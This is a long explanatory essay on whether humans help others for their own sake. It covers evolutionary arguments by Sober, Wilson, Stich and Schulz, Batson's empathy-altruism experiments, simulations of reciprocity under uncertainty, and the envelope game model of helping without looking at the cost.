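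The evolutionary argument assumes that a hedonist parent will stop providing care once it no longer makes her feel better. An experimenter may likewise assume that a hedonist will walk away from a suffering stranger if leaving is an easier way to feel better than helping. Both assumptions require that people give up an instrumental desire when it stops serving its purpose. Anyone who agrees with Stich that a desire to help might survive contrary evidence has a reason to question both.

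Sesardic also found it surprising that Sober and Wilson were so critical of Batson's research, which had already produced results, while relying on an argument they admitted was largely speculative. Sober and Wilson compared mechanisms as abstract arrangements of beliefs and desires, but researchers knew little about the physiology underlying them. Two mechanisms that seem to need the same resources in a diagram might take very different amounts of brain tissue or time. Sesardic expected many judgements about reliability and availability to need revision as researchers learned more.

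### The cost of working out whether to help

Schulz defended Sober and Wilson's argument against Stich in 2011. He has since tried to answer the objection that an egoist with the right fixed assumptions could behave just like an altruist. In *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither?* (2013), he accepts that such egoists could evolve but argues that they would not be evolutionarily stable. One reason to expect this is that an egoistic mother whose assumption never changes would reason from her own comfort to her child's welfare every time and always reach the same conclusion. A mutant that started from the child's welfare would help just as reliably with one less step. The advantage might be very small, however, and selection acts only weakly on small differences.

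Sober and Wilson treated altruism and hedonism as needing roughly equal energy, but in *Altruism, egoism, or neither* (2016), Schulz argues that some ways of deciding whether to help take less mental work than others. He thinks organisms therefore often face pressure to move away from purely egoistic motives.

Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, develop the idea by asking how an animal could decide whom to help and when. The right answer depends on how closely the two animals are related, how likely the recipient is to return the help, and whether others will reward help or punish a refusal. These quantities appear in Hamilton's rule and in the conditions for direct and indirect reciprocity. An animal would have to estimate them, where a theorist can simply assume their values, and combine them before the chance to help had passed.

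Few animals could do this, but an animal only needs some mechanism that leads it to help on roughly the right occasions. Many organisms help without any desires, as when cells in a body benefit other cells at their own expense. Piccinini and Schulz therefore reject the common view that egoism is the default explanation of helping. Reflexes and other automatic responses evolved earlier and are simpler, so anyone arguing for any kind of motive must first explain why a reflex would not have been enough.

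They answer that a reflex is too rigid when there are many ways to help. A sick child, a hungry one and one who has wandered off need different things, and a parent has to work out which. If she has a terminal desire for the child to be well, she only has to decide how to help, whereas an egoist also has to decide each time whether helping serves her own interests.

Some made-up numbers show when this saving matters. Suppose that helping a needy child pays on 19 occasions out of 20, with a gain of 10 units of fitness, and wastes 2 units on the other. A parent who always helps averages

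0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 2 = 9.4.

A parent who first works out whether helping will bring a net benefit, and is always right, avoids wasted help and averages 9.5 minus whatever she loses by calculating. Calculating is therefore worthwhile only if she loses less than 0.1 by doing it. It also has to be very accurate. If she wrongly refuses on 2% of the occasions when helping would have brought a net benefit, she loses 0.95 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.19, nearly twice as much as calculating could save her.

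Piccinini and Schulz expect an innate desire to help as an end in itself when occasions for help are fairly easy to recognise, helping takes relatively little from the helper, the benefit is relatively large, and the help needed varies too much for a reflex. In *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism*, they add that the desire must be reliably useful from one generation to the next, so that nobody needs to learn it. Helping one's own needy children fits these conditions well.

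The argument is strongest against an egoist who works out whether helping will bring repayment, status or a mate. It is weaker against Stich's hedonist mother, who has the much easier task of judging whether helping will make her feel better, and whose distress has already alerted her to the child's need. Piccinini and Schulz see a difficulty for egoists who help relatives other than their children. If an animal's sense of its own well-being tracks how many offspring it will have, it won't feed a hungry brother when doing so would leave it with fewer offspring, even if Hamilton's rule favours the help. An animal that felt bad whenever its brother was hungry would feed him, but they think it biologically implausible that an egoist's feelings would track its relatives' reproduction in this way. That is a claim about how feelings evolved, and the effort of calculation does not establish it.

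### Concern that has to be learned

Helping others sometimes benefits an animal reliably throughout its life, but only if it happens to live among the right companions. Wolves, vervet monkeys and vampire bats depend on other group members, who may share food or take it without sharing, and who come and go. An innate desire to help everyone in the group would let free riders exploit an animal, and calculating the likely benefit of helping each time would require too much information.

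Piccinini and Schulz think that animals in this position can learn whom to care about. When an animal acts on a desire to help a companion that shares, its companions may accept it, groom it or give it food, and these rewards strengthen the desire. Bonding rituals can have the same effect by making a companion's presence rewarding in itself. The result is the "non-classical" altruism described earlier, a terminal desire for another's good acquired through benefits to oneself. Their human example is military training and combat, which often lead soldiers to care about their comrades much as they care about their families.

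Rewards of this kind can only strengthen a desire that already exists. Piccinini and Schulz infer that learned concern usually begins with some innate concern, since an egoist would seldom have enough information to arrive at a desire to help. They acknowledge that an animal might respond to the same rewards by working out how to obtain them, and so remain an egoist, but they regard this response as maladaptive and set it aside. Since an animal might respond this way, we cannot tell which motive it has acquired just from knowing that it was rewarded for helping.

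The two motives should lead to different behaviour when the rewards stop. Piccinini and Schulz predict that if people bond with non-relatives and are rewarded for wanting to help them, they will probably go on helping for a long time without further encouragement. An egoist who had been helping for the rewards would have no such reason to continue. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test. Even if people do go on helping after the rewards stop, they might not continue once helping brings losses, which could gradually weaken the learned desire to help by the same process that strengthened it.

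Stich and Schulz have not settled their disagreement. They now write the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on empirical approaches to altruism with John Doris and Lachlan Walmsley, and the four revised it in 2025. The entry describes Piccinini and Schulz's account at length but leaves the role of evolutionary biology in the debate for further investigation.

### From children to strangers and rivals

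Parental care is an unusually favourable case for this argument. Blackmore objects in *Review of Unto Others* that it is the least peculiar kind of human caring and the easiest to explain. Helping a child nearly always serves the parent's fitness, so a parent who becomes less willing to help after a few disappointments is usually making a mistake. A reliable parent therefore keeps helping, whatever the evidence seems to suggest.

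Steady help can be a disadvantage with unrelated partners, because a player who always wants to help everyone is as easy to exploit as the unconditional helpers in the repeated donation game. An instrumental desire to help, which fades when help isn't returned, may therefore work very well with strangers, even though it works poorly for looking after a baby.

Piccinini and Schulz rightly say that people often cannot tell whether a stranger will repay them. But ignoring strangers saves just as much calculation as caring about them, so the saving does not show that selection would favour caring. Suppose that helping a stranger brings a gain of 3 one time in five and a loss of 2 the other four times. Always helping then averages 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = −1. Someone who helped only on the good occasions would average 0.6, minus the loss from the effort of telling them apart. If that loss exceeds 0.6,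 or the occasions cannot be told apart, the best policy is never to help.

The table shows which motive Piccinini and Schulz's conditions favour for different recipients. The last row extends their reasoning to rivals, whom they do not discuss.

| Recipient | When helping tends to raise the helper's fitness | Motive that the conditions favour |
|---|---|---|
| Needy child, partner or close relative | Nearly always, if the cost is modest | Innate terminal concern |
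| Injured member of the same group | When the helper depends on the group's strength and help is cheap | Perhaps innate terminal concern |
| Healthy member of the same group | When that member also contributes | Learned terminal concern |
| Stranger in a trade | When the stranger pays | Self-interest |
| Rival for food, mates or territory | Seldom | No motive to help |

Piccinini and Schulz describe trade between strangers as egoistic, yet they predict that many economic dealings outside the family are partly altruistic. Both can be true if the altruism appears mainly among colleagues, neighbours and regular customers, who have had time to form attachments.

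Concern that evolved for one's own children might also reach strangers by accident. A parent's desire to comfort a baby may arise whenever a baby cries, and somebody else's baby cries in much the same way. The adult might then want the unfamiliar baby to be comfortable for its own sake, just as a bird feeds a cuckoo chick in its nest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who want to help a stray cat they find by the road.

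But Piccinini and Schulz cite research in which the intensity of empathy varied with whether the other person belonged to the same group and had behaved fairly in the past. Selection would also tend to narrow any accidental concern that regularly and greatly reduced the fitness of those who felt it. Some concern for strangers may have other origins, such as norms that people acquire from their culture. This possibility is one reason for the doubts in Stich's *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* (2016).

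Terminal concern for one's own side can worsen conflict with rivals. A mother who cares deeply about her hungry child has a reason to take food from another family, and the more she cares, the stronger that reason is. Bonding may have a similar effect on groups. A review that Piccinini and Schulz cite found evidence that oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, promotes trust and cooperation within a group but also aggression towards outsiders. So we can infer little about how an agent would treat everyone else from evidence that it cares about someone for that person's own sake.

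Even a parent's terminal concern for their own child may be too weak to decide what the parent does. Sesardic describes a father who plays tennis instead of volunteering at his daughter's school but would drop his racket if there were an emergency there. One fixed degree of concern can explain both choices. If he gives others' welfare a fifth of the weight he gives his own, and missing tennis would lower his own welfare by 1 unit, then an afternoon of volunteering that does the school 3 units of good counts for only 0.6 with him, so he plays. Helping in an emergency might do 30 units of good, which counts for 6, so he goes. Sober and Wilson's argument, if it succeeds, shows that a parent gives the child's welfare enough weight to produce dependable care. It gives no reason to expect the same weight for a stranger's welfare, or any weight for a rival's.

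## Experiments on whether people help for others' sake

Over four decades, Daniel Batson and his colleagues have run dozens of experiments to look for terminal concern among strangers. American students learn that someone they have never met is in trouble, and then get an unexpected chance to help. Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis is that feeling empathy for a person in need produces a terminal desire for that need to end. He uses "empathy" to mean feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender towards someone, as distinct from personal distress, which is feeling upset or anxious oneself.

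People who feel more empathy help more, but their motive may still be self-interested. Empathy for someone who is suffering is unpleasant, and they may help in order to end that feeling or to avoid guilt later. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, use a story about two colleagues to explain how to tell such motives apart. Suzie, who loves music, is suddenly attentive to Frank, who has money. Frank cannot tell whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. Then her father sends her two tickets and she invites John, which suggests that she mainly wanted to go to the concert.

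The tickets let Suzie go to the concert without Frank. Batson's experiments likewise let people get the selfish benefit of helping without having to help. If they wanted only that benefit, fewer of them should help than when helping is the only way to get it.

### An easy way out

In the best-known experiment, published by Batson and four colleagues in 1981, 44 women each watched a recording of another student, Elaine, pretending to receive electric shocks at random intervals while she performed a task. The women thought the shocks were real and that they were watching live. After two trials, Elaine said that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked the woman watching whether she would take Elaine's place.

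If they refused to take the shocks, half of the women could leave, while the others would have to watch eight more trials. To vary empathy, the experimenters gave each woman a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, showing values and interests either very similar to the participant's or very different. Earlier research suggested that people feel more empathy for those they consider similar to themselves. The table shows how many agreed to take the shocks.

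| If she refused, the woman | Elaine seemed different (low empathy) | Elaine seemed similar (high empathy) |
|---|---|---|
| Could leave | 18% | 91% |
| Had to watch eight more trials | 64% | 82% |

Someone who only wants to stop being upset by the sight of Elaine should leave if she can. The women who had little in common with Elaine tended to leave. Among those who resembled her, ten out of eleven offered to take the shocks even though they were free to go. Each group had only 11 members, so the gap between 91 and 82 per cent is one person, while the gap between 64 and 18 per cent is five. Batson's group found the same pattern in further experiments, some of which varied the ease of escape in another way or involved a different kind of need.

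This concern had limits. When Elaine seemed different from them and the women could leave, nine out of eleven left while she was still due to receive shocks. In a later experiment, where the researchers described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", even people who felt a good deal of empathy helped less if escape was easy. That is compatible with altruism, since people can care about Elaine's pain and still care more about their own. But it suggests that whatever concern the experiments detected was fairly easy to outweigh.

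Leaving the room relieves distress only if people then stop thinking about what they saw. Few people would expect to feel fine after leaving their own mother in distress. An egoist can build on suggestions by the psychologists Martin Hoffman and Harvey Hornstein and say that the women who felt empathy expected to keep thinking about Elaine after they left. They could then have felt better only by taking her place, whether or not they could leave. In 2009 Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this by varying how easily people expected to escape such thoughts. Empathy was still associated with helping when people expected escape to be easy, so relief from distress is probably not the main motive in situations like these.

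### Disapproval and guilt

People who feel empathy may help because they fear others will think badly of them if they don't. In 1986 Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues gave students notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student who hoped to find a friend. They asked some to imagine how she felt and others to stay objective. The students could then volunteer to spend time with her as part of a study of friendship.

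In the private version, the notes and the student's answer were sent in sealed envelopes. The professor who received the answer would not know what Janet had written, and Janet would never learn that anyone had refused to meet her. In the public version, both Janet and the experimenter would know if the student refused. Students who felt more empathy offered more help in both versions, even though the private one brought *q*, the chance in the reputation models that others learn of a refusal, close to zero.

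*Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation* (McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough, 2024) reports a preregistered replication of this experiment with 280 undergraduates. Making the decision public did not significantly increase helping, which counts against fear of disapproval as the main motive. But asking students to imagine Janet's feelings did not significantly increase it either. Students who reported more empathy helped more, but because the instructions had no significant effect, this is only a correlation, and compassionate people may help for other reasons. McCauley and colleagues call the replication partially successful. They also found signs that students who believe in caring for the needy were genuinely concerned, while those who like to display their moral character helped to avoid disapproval.

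The instructions may not work as Batson assumed. A preregistered online study of 680 participants by William McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) confirmed that empathy goes with helping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, it also found that asking people to imagine another's feelings may do little to increase empathy, while asking them to stay objective reduces it. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) combined the results of many experiments and found the same. If so, experiments like Fultz's compare people's ordinary empathy with reduced empathy. They would still show that empathy makes people more willing to help, unless being told to stay objective also reduces helping for some reason other than lower empathy.

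The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that many participants believed God wanted them to help and would punish them for refusing, especially where they felt empathy. Sealed envelopes would not remove this motive, since these participants would expect God to know what they chose. Batson's group has not tested this explanation. One way to test it would be to compare believers with atheists.

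Guilt is harder to remove than an audience, because people can feel guilty when no one is watching. Batson's group tried to weaken it by giving people a good excuse not to help. In one of three experiments published in 1988, students saw that either five or two of the seven people already asked had agreed to help a young woman. Someone who helps only to avoid guilt should find it easier to refuse when most others have refused. Students who felt little empathy helped less in that case, but those who felt more empathy did not help less.

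Another of these experiments measured effort. Students could volunteer to take a person's remaining shocks, but only if they passed a qualifying test. The experimenters told some students that most people pass the test and others that most fail. A student who only wants a clear conscience can volunteer for the hard test and then not try, since nobody could blame her for failing. Students with low empathy did worse when they believed the test was hard to pass, while those with high empathy did better, as if they wanted to qualify for the shocks.

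This is good evidence that they were not just looking for an excuse. It is weaker evidence against guilt in general, because some people may expect to feel guilty however good their excuse is, and they might also try harder when the test was hard.

### The pleasure of helping

Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. If so, people who expect their mood to improve soon anyway should have less reason to help. Mark Schaller and Cialdini tested this in 1988. The amount of help people offered fitted the mood explanation better, but the result was statistically reliable only in an unplanned analysis that accounted for the time of semester. The proportion of people who helped fitted altruism at least as well. In two experiments Batson's group published in 1989, people who felt empathy still helped when they expected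 their mood to improve anyway. Batson and Shaw conclude that the mood explanation is probably wrong, but acknowledge that Cialdini's group disagreed.

People might instead help for the satisfaction of being the one who helped. Batson's group told students that they would be able to spare someone electric shocks without giving anything up. Some then learned that by chance they would not get to help, and some that by chance the person would no longer receive any shocks. Among students who felt empathy, mood improved more when the person was spared the shocks, whether or not the student had helped.

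The people who helped could still have been seeking the pleasure of seeing someone's life improve. In *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991), students chose between hearing a second interview with a woman in need and hearing one with someone else. They were told there was a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance that her situation would have improved by then. If they hoped to share her joy, they should have chosen her more often when improvement was more likely. Students who felt empathy chose her more often than the others did, but a higher chance of improvement did not make them more likely to choose her.

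An altruist will usually be pleased when their help succeeds, because people tend to be pleased when they get what they want. So feeling good after helping does not show that someone helped in order to feel good.

### A merged sense of self

Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) raised a different objection, suggesting that people who feel close to someone stop distinguishing sharply between that person and themselves, so that helping the other is partly helping oneself. They asked participants to choose the pair of overlapping circles that best described their relationship with the person in need, and to rate how far they would use "we" for the two of them. In three studies, this sense of oneness seemed to explain the help, and empathy seemed to play no causal part. Batson's group criticised the methods and ran two experiments designed to avoid the problems, in which empathy again had a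 clear role.

Even if oneness does lead people to help, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether that would make the help selfish. A 30-year-old woman who saves for her old age is looking after herself, because she will be the same person at 70. Choosing heavily overlapping circles shows that someone feels close to Elaine or thinks the two of them are alike, not that she believes she is Elaine. A woman who offers to take Elaine's place knows that she will feel the shocks instead of Elaine.

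### What remains in dispute

Batson thinks that no known egoistic explanation, or combination of them, can account for all these results, so he accepts the empathy-altruism hypothesis, pending new evidence or a better egoistic explanation. Sober and Wilson thought the experiments inconclusive. They suggested, for example, a revised version of the mood explanation, in which someone saddened by another's suffering wants the particular relief that comes from helping. An unrelated treat would not provide that relief, so she would help even if she expected a treat. Batson replied that experiments had already ruled out their explanations.

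May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, defends Batson by arguing that this revised explanation is not egoistic. He considers desires that involve both oneself and someone else. In one example, Milhouse wants to steal a kiss from Lisa and does not care whether she likes it. In another, Nate sees a woman trapped under a car and wants to save her. Unlike Milhouse, Nate cannot get what he wants unless the other person benefits, so May calls the woman an "essential beneficiary" of Nate's desire. He argues that if such a desire is terminal, it is altruistic, even though it also involves Nate himself.

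So if the saddened helper's terminal desire is to feel better by relieving this person's need, the desire can be satisfied only if that person benefits, and egoism is false. Sober and Wilson could answer that her terminal desire is only to feel better, and that she believes only helping will work. That desire would be egoistic, but this explanation can be tested, because an experimenter could try to change what she believes about her moods.

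In 2010, Stich, Doris and Roedder found gaps in the case for altruism, although they thought social psychology was more promising than evolutionary arguments for or against it. Disproving egoism would also not be enough to show that people are altruistic, since they might help out of duty, to obey a norm or from habit.

Someone like Stich's hedonist mother, who has a fixed assumption about her own feelings, might take Elaine's shocks even when free to leave, and an experimenter could not tell her from an altruist. The experiments are more informative about whether people help because they fear punishment or a bad reputation. The students who read Janet's notes in private could refuse without anyone knowing that they had turned down a person in need, and those who felt empathy still offered more time. Such fear does not explain that difference well, although anyone who volunteered would meet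 Janet and may have hoped for her thanks.

### Who took part

Batson's participants were all American and nearly all students. Stich argues that even if they were altruists, this would show only that some people care about others for their own sake, not that selection gave this concern to the species. He draws on a 2010 paper in which Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan showed that people from rich, industrialised Western countries often give unusual results in psychological experiments. Americans are often unusual even within this group, and American students are often unusual compared with other Americans.

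That is enough to refute Thomas Hobbes, who held that nobody ever gives except for their own good, but it doesn't establish a general human trait. Concern for strangers might be common in some cultures and rare in others, depending on the norms people grow up with. Stich therefore calls for adapting Batson's experiments to other cultures, and for more research on when those cultures expect people to help.

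Studies of toddlers are also relevant, since toddlers have had less time to absorb a culture. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-olds will cross a room, unasked, to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped. They do so even if they have to leave a new toy, and whether or not their parents are there. In another study, there was some evidence that rewarding 20-month-olds for helping made them less inclined to help afterwards, which would be odd if they had been helping for rewards. Chimpanzees sometimes help spontaneously too, which suggests that the tendency may be older than our species.

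Nobody has tried to rule out selfish motives in toddlers as thoroughly as Batson did in students. The children may have earned smiles and praise for helping at home, or they may want approval from the adult present, although children seem to learn to manage their reputations only later. Picking up a peg also takes little effort, so a child with even a slight wish to help would do it.

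## Why selection for repayment can produce help that does not calculate

The people in Batson's experiments helped someone in obvious distress. Economists have found that people also give money to strangers who have no particular need of it. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much, if any, to give to another. The two play once and never learn each other's identity, so a selfish player would keep everything. In 2011 the economist Christoph Engel combined the results of more than a hundred such experiments and found that players gave away about 28 per cent on average. Just over a third gave nothing, and about one in six gave half.

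People do similar things outside the laboratory. In *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, Krasnow and Delton (2016) give the example of a traveller who tips a waiter in a foreign restaurant she never plans to visit again. The waiter cannot return the favour, and nobody she knows will hear about it.

Some researchers concluded that selection for repayment could not have produced this generosity, and looked to group selection or cultural norms instead. Others think selection for repayment is enough. One explanation is that people can never be sure they won't meet someone again. Another is that people who visibly ignore what they lose by helping make more attractive partners.

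### The cheaper mistake

Suppose again that helping takes 1 from the helper and gives the partner 3, and that repeated relationships last ten rounds on average. An agent meets a stranger and does not know whether they will meet again. If it helps and they never meet again, it loses 1. If it refuses and the meeting turns out to be the first of many with a tit-for-tat player, it ends up with 3 instead of an average of 20, which is 17 less.

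Since one mistake costs 17 times as much as the other, the agent should help even when it will probably never see the stranger again. If *m* is the chance that the relationship will continue, helping is the better bet when 17*m* is greater than 1 − *m*, which means when *m* is above 1/18, or about 6%. For other values the condition is

*m* × (*b* − *c*) × *w*/(1 − *w*) > *c*,

where *w* is the chance of another round in a repeated relationship. The left side is what the agent can expect to gain from later rounds, and the right side is what it pays now.

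*Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) simulated selection on agents in this position. Each population had 500 agents and evolved for 10,000 generations. In every generation the agents met in random pairs, some for a single round and some for an uncertain number of rounds. Before deciding, each agent saw a number that tended to be higher in repeated meetings. This number stood for all the cues people might use, such as a stranger's local accent or their own distance from home. The agent then either played tit-for-tat or refused to cooperate in every round. Agents with higher payoffs tended to leave more offspring, which inherited their parent's way of deciding, with occasional small mutations.

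In the first set of simulations, the agents used the cue and the overall frequency of one-shot meetings to judge, as accurately as the information allowed, whether a meeting was more likely to be one-shot or repeated. Selection could change how often they helped after concluding that a meeting was one-shot. That rate started near zero, and standard theory predicts that it will stay there.

It rose in most of the simulations. The table gives three cases in which half of all meetings were one-shot and the benefit of helping was three times what the helper gave up.

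| Chance that an agent is wrong when it believes a meeting is one-shot | Average length of repeated meetings | How often such agents evolved to help |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 rounds | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 47% |

Helping has the higher expected payoff in all three cases if the partner is sure to play tit-for-tat when the meeting is repeated. In the last case, for example, the expected gain from later rounds is 0.07 × 18 = 1.26, slightly more than the 1 lost by helping. Selection is weak when the margin is this small, which is probably why the rate stayed well below 100%.

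In the second set of simulations, agents always helped if they believed a meeting was repeated and refused if they believed it was one-shot. Selection could change how much evidence they needed to conclude that a meeting was one-shot. With the same costs and benefits, they evolved to need so much evidence that they helped in about 60% of meetings that really were one-shot and refused in only about 1% of repeated ones.

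Delton and colleagues ran 3,000 simulations of each type. They varied the benefit of help from 1.5 to 10 times its cost, the average length of repeated meetings from 2 to 100 rounds, and the share of one-shot meetings from 10% to 90%. One-shot generosity failed to evolve mainly where cooperation brought no net benefit in repeated meetings either. The results were similar when agents sometimes refused by accident and their partners never forgave a refusal.

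### Agents that refuse first and help later

The agents in these simulations could only play tit-for-tat or always refuse to help. Luke McNally and Colin Tanner objected in 2011 that this leaves out hesitant agents, which refuse at first and start to help if the relationship continues. It also leaves out forgiving agents, which start to help once a partner stops refusing.

A hesitant agent loses much less by mistaking a long relationship for a one-shot meeting, because it can start helping once a second round reveals the mistake. Against tit-for-tat, it saves 1 in the first round and misses a benefit of 3 in the second, if there is one, after which both players help. With a 0.9 chance of another round, its expected loss is 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7 instead of 17. Helping at the first meeting is then better on average only if the chance that the relationship is a long one is above 37%, compared with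 6% before.

In *Reply to McNally and Tanner* (2011), Delton and colleagues accept that hesitant strategies might weaken selection for generosity but say that its direction would stay the same. In the example, the direction changes. An agent with a 16% chance of meeting the stranger again should help if its only alternative is to refuse forever, but should refuse first if it can make amends later. Delton and colleagues also reply that hesitant agents poorly model the behaviour they wanted to explain, because people are often generous to strangers at the first opportunity. But the simulations were supposed to explain that generosity, and they do so only if a first refusal is hard to put right.

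Matthew Zefferman made a related objection in 2014, using four sets of his own simulations. In *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*, Delton and Krasnow (2014) report that the first two sets reproduced their result. In the other two, which allowed a different mixture of strategies, one-shot cooperation did not evolve. Zefferman concluded that uncertainty was not enough to explain human generosity and that cultural selection of norms was also needed.

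Delton and Krasnow answer that in those two sets the best first move was to refuse, even when an agent was certain that the relationship would be long. An agent therefore lost nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a short one, and their own model also predicts no generosity in that case. They had assumed that people cooperate in long relationships and asked only what uncertainty adds, whereas Zefferman also wanted to explain that cooperation.

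The two sides seem to agree about the mathematics, but they disagree about whether people's ancestors could usually recover from a bad start. As an example of a bad start that cannot be put right, Delton and Krasnow describe a traveller who refuses to share a taxi with a stranger at the airport, then discovers at a job interview the next day that the stranger is head of the department.

### A bet, a bias or a wish

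The agents in the first set of simulations conclude that a meeting is one-shot whenever that is more likely than not, so helping after reaching this conclusion need not be irrational. A selfish agent that kept track of the exact odds would also help a stranger whom it had a 16% chance of meeting again, just as people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. It would be betting on another meeting and would need no concern for the stranger.

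The two sets of simulations produced generosity in different ways, and the difference matters if the agents become better at telling which meetings are one-shot. Agents in the second set help because they think the meeting may be repeated. In the example, the average cue was two standard deviations higher in repeated meetings than in one-shot meetings. If that gap grew to six and the agents kept their evolved standard of evidence, then without evolving further they would help in only about 4% of one-shot meetings, down from 60%.

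Agents in the first set help at an inherited rate even when they believe that a meeting is one-shot. Even if their beliefs became almost perfectly accurate, they would keep helping at that rate until selection lowered it. People may have dispositions like this. Krasnow and Delton compare one-shot generosity to men's attraction to women who use contraception. The attraction evolved because it led to children, but it does not depend on any belief about having them.

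This second kind of generosity is closer to terminal concern, since it does not depend on an expected return. But the model specifies only the agent's probability of helping, not whether it wants the partner to do well. The agent could help out of sympathy, but also out of habit, because it likes being generous or because it dislikes refusing. We would expect a sympathetic agent to look for other ways to help when the usual one failed, but the simulated agents had only one.

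Delton and colleagues suggest that selection may have made people generous even when they see nothing to gain. They note that players in economic games give less when the experimenters make anonymity obvious instead of merely promising it. This fits the idea of a bet, because it suggests that some players had not fully believed the promise. They also cite an experiment published in 2005 in which people gave more when they saw a stylised pair of eyes, but Stephanie Northover and colleagues found no such effect when they combined the available studies in 2017.

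Better information should also weaken selection for this generosity in the long run. In the simulations, the ease of telling the two kinds of meeting apart explained only about 1% of the variation in how often agents in the first set helped. But Delton and colleagues did not test agents that were very good at telling them apart. The largest gap they tested between the cues was three standard deviations, which produced the 7% error in the table. With a gap of four, the error would be about 2.3%, and the expected gain from later rounds would fall to 0.023 × 18 = 0.41. This is less than the 1 that an agent gives up by helping, so selection would favour refusing.

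The required accuracy depends on what the agent stands to lose. If relationships last a hundred rounds and help is worth ten times what the helper gives up, helping is worthwhile whenever the chance of meeting again is above about 0.1%, so even an agent that is rarely wrong should be generous. An agent that gains little from its partners should be much less generous. If a partner's help is worth only 1.5 times what the agent gives up by helping, a ten-round relationship brings it an average net gain of 4.5 times that amount after the first round, and it should help only if the chance of meeting again is above 22%.

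### The envelope game

People often admire those who help without asking how much they will have to give up, even though an agent that helps in the hope of repayment would always want to know more about its chances of being repaid. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, give the example of asking a colleague to proofread a paper. A colleague who agrees at once makes a better impression than one who first asks how many pages it has. They devised the envelope game to explain why.

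Call the players Clara and Tom. Each round has four steps:

1. An envelope arrives containing the amount that Clara can gain by refusing to help. It is usually low but occasionally high.
2. Clara decides whether to open the envelope.
3. She decides whether to help.
4. Tom, who has seen whether she looked and whether she helped, decides whether to stay or leave. If he stays, there is another round with probability *w*.

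Suppose that when Clara helps, she and Tom each get 1. When she refuses, Tom loses 5 and she gets the amount in the envelope, which is 12 one time in five and 2 otherwise. If *w* is 0.8 and Tom always stays, the game lasts five rounds on average, so Clara earns an average of 5 by always helping.

If Tom leaves only when Clara refuses to help, she loses nothing by looking in the envelope. When she finds 2, she helps, because staying with Tom is worth 5 to her. When she finds 12, she takes it and he leaves. Tom then gains 1 in four rounds out of five and loses 5 in the other, so he loses 0.2 per round on average. He would do better not to interact with her at all.

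Now suppose that Tom also leaves if Clara looks. Once she has opened the envelope, she will lose him whatever she does next, so she may as well refuse and take the money. On average that brings her

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.

She gets 5 if she helps without opening the envelope, so she does better not to look. Refusing without looking would also get her only 4 on average before Tom left. Tom gets 5 on average by staying with her, so neither can gain by changing strategy.

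In general, let *h* be what Clara gets in each round when she helps, *L* the low temptation, *H* the high one and *p* the probability that the temptation is low. Helping without looking is an equilibrium if

*h*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *pL* + (1 − *p*)*H*.

For Clara to help without looking, the relationship has to be worth at least as much to her as the average temptation. If she can look freely, it has to be worth at least as much as the highest temptation, because otherwise she would refuse when the temptation is highest. Looking therefore matters when the relationship's value lies between the average and the highest temptation. The table shows how the example changes when only the high temptation varies.

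| High temptation | Average temptation | If Tom leaves only when she refuses | If Tom also leaves when she looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | She always helps | She helps without looking |
| 12 | 4 | She refuses when the temptation is high | She helps without looking |
| 20 | 5.6 | She refuses when the temptation is high | She refuses |

Tom would leave a partner who looked and then helped, even though looking does him no harm, because a partner who looks may refuse next time. Hoffman and colleagues show that if there is even a small chance that Clara will look, he is better off taking into account whether she does.

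Neither player has to work this out. Hoffman and colleagues simulated thousands of populations, each starting with a random mix of strategies, and let the successful strategies spread. Some populations settled on helping without looking, provided that enough partners left those who looked. In others, everyone refused to help, which is always an equilibrium of the game. People in a population that helps without looking might simply feel that it is wrong to look.

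Not looking can also evolve when two players meet only once, as long as the partner can leave before the helper acts. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) analyses a single meeting in which the first player chooses whether to look, the second chooses whether to stay, and the first then decides whether to help. But nobody can respond to that final decision, so a selfish player who has not looked will help only if helping is better for her on average.

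### Whether ignoring the cost means caring

Hoffman and colleagues conclude from their model that "authentic altruism" is possible. People who think only of the good they do for others earn more trust, and that trust can be worth more than the occasional heavy loss from helping. Selection or learning could therefore favour people who would help even without a reward.

The model supports part of this conclusion by explaining how a disposition to help without considering what one might lose could spread because of its rewards, even though the person who has it never thinks about those rewards. But Clara's strategy is only to leave the envelope closed and help, and she might do this because she loves Tom, because she has promised, or because her religion forbids her to consider what she might lose. Tom could rely on her equally in each case.

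The equilibrium condition also does not depend on how much good Clara does. Tom has to gain something or he would not stay, but she earns his trust by ignoring temptation. The separation between doing good and earning trust is sharper in the model of moral rules in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*. People in that model contribute at a personal sacrifice to show that they will repay trust later, and they do so under the same conditions even if the contribution benefits nobody. A group could demand painful displays of loyalty for the same reason that it demands help.

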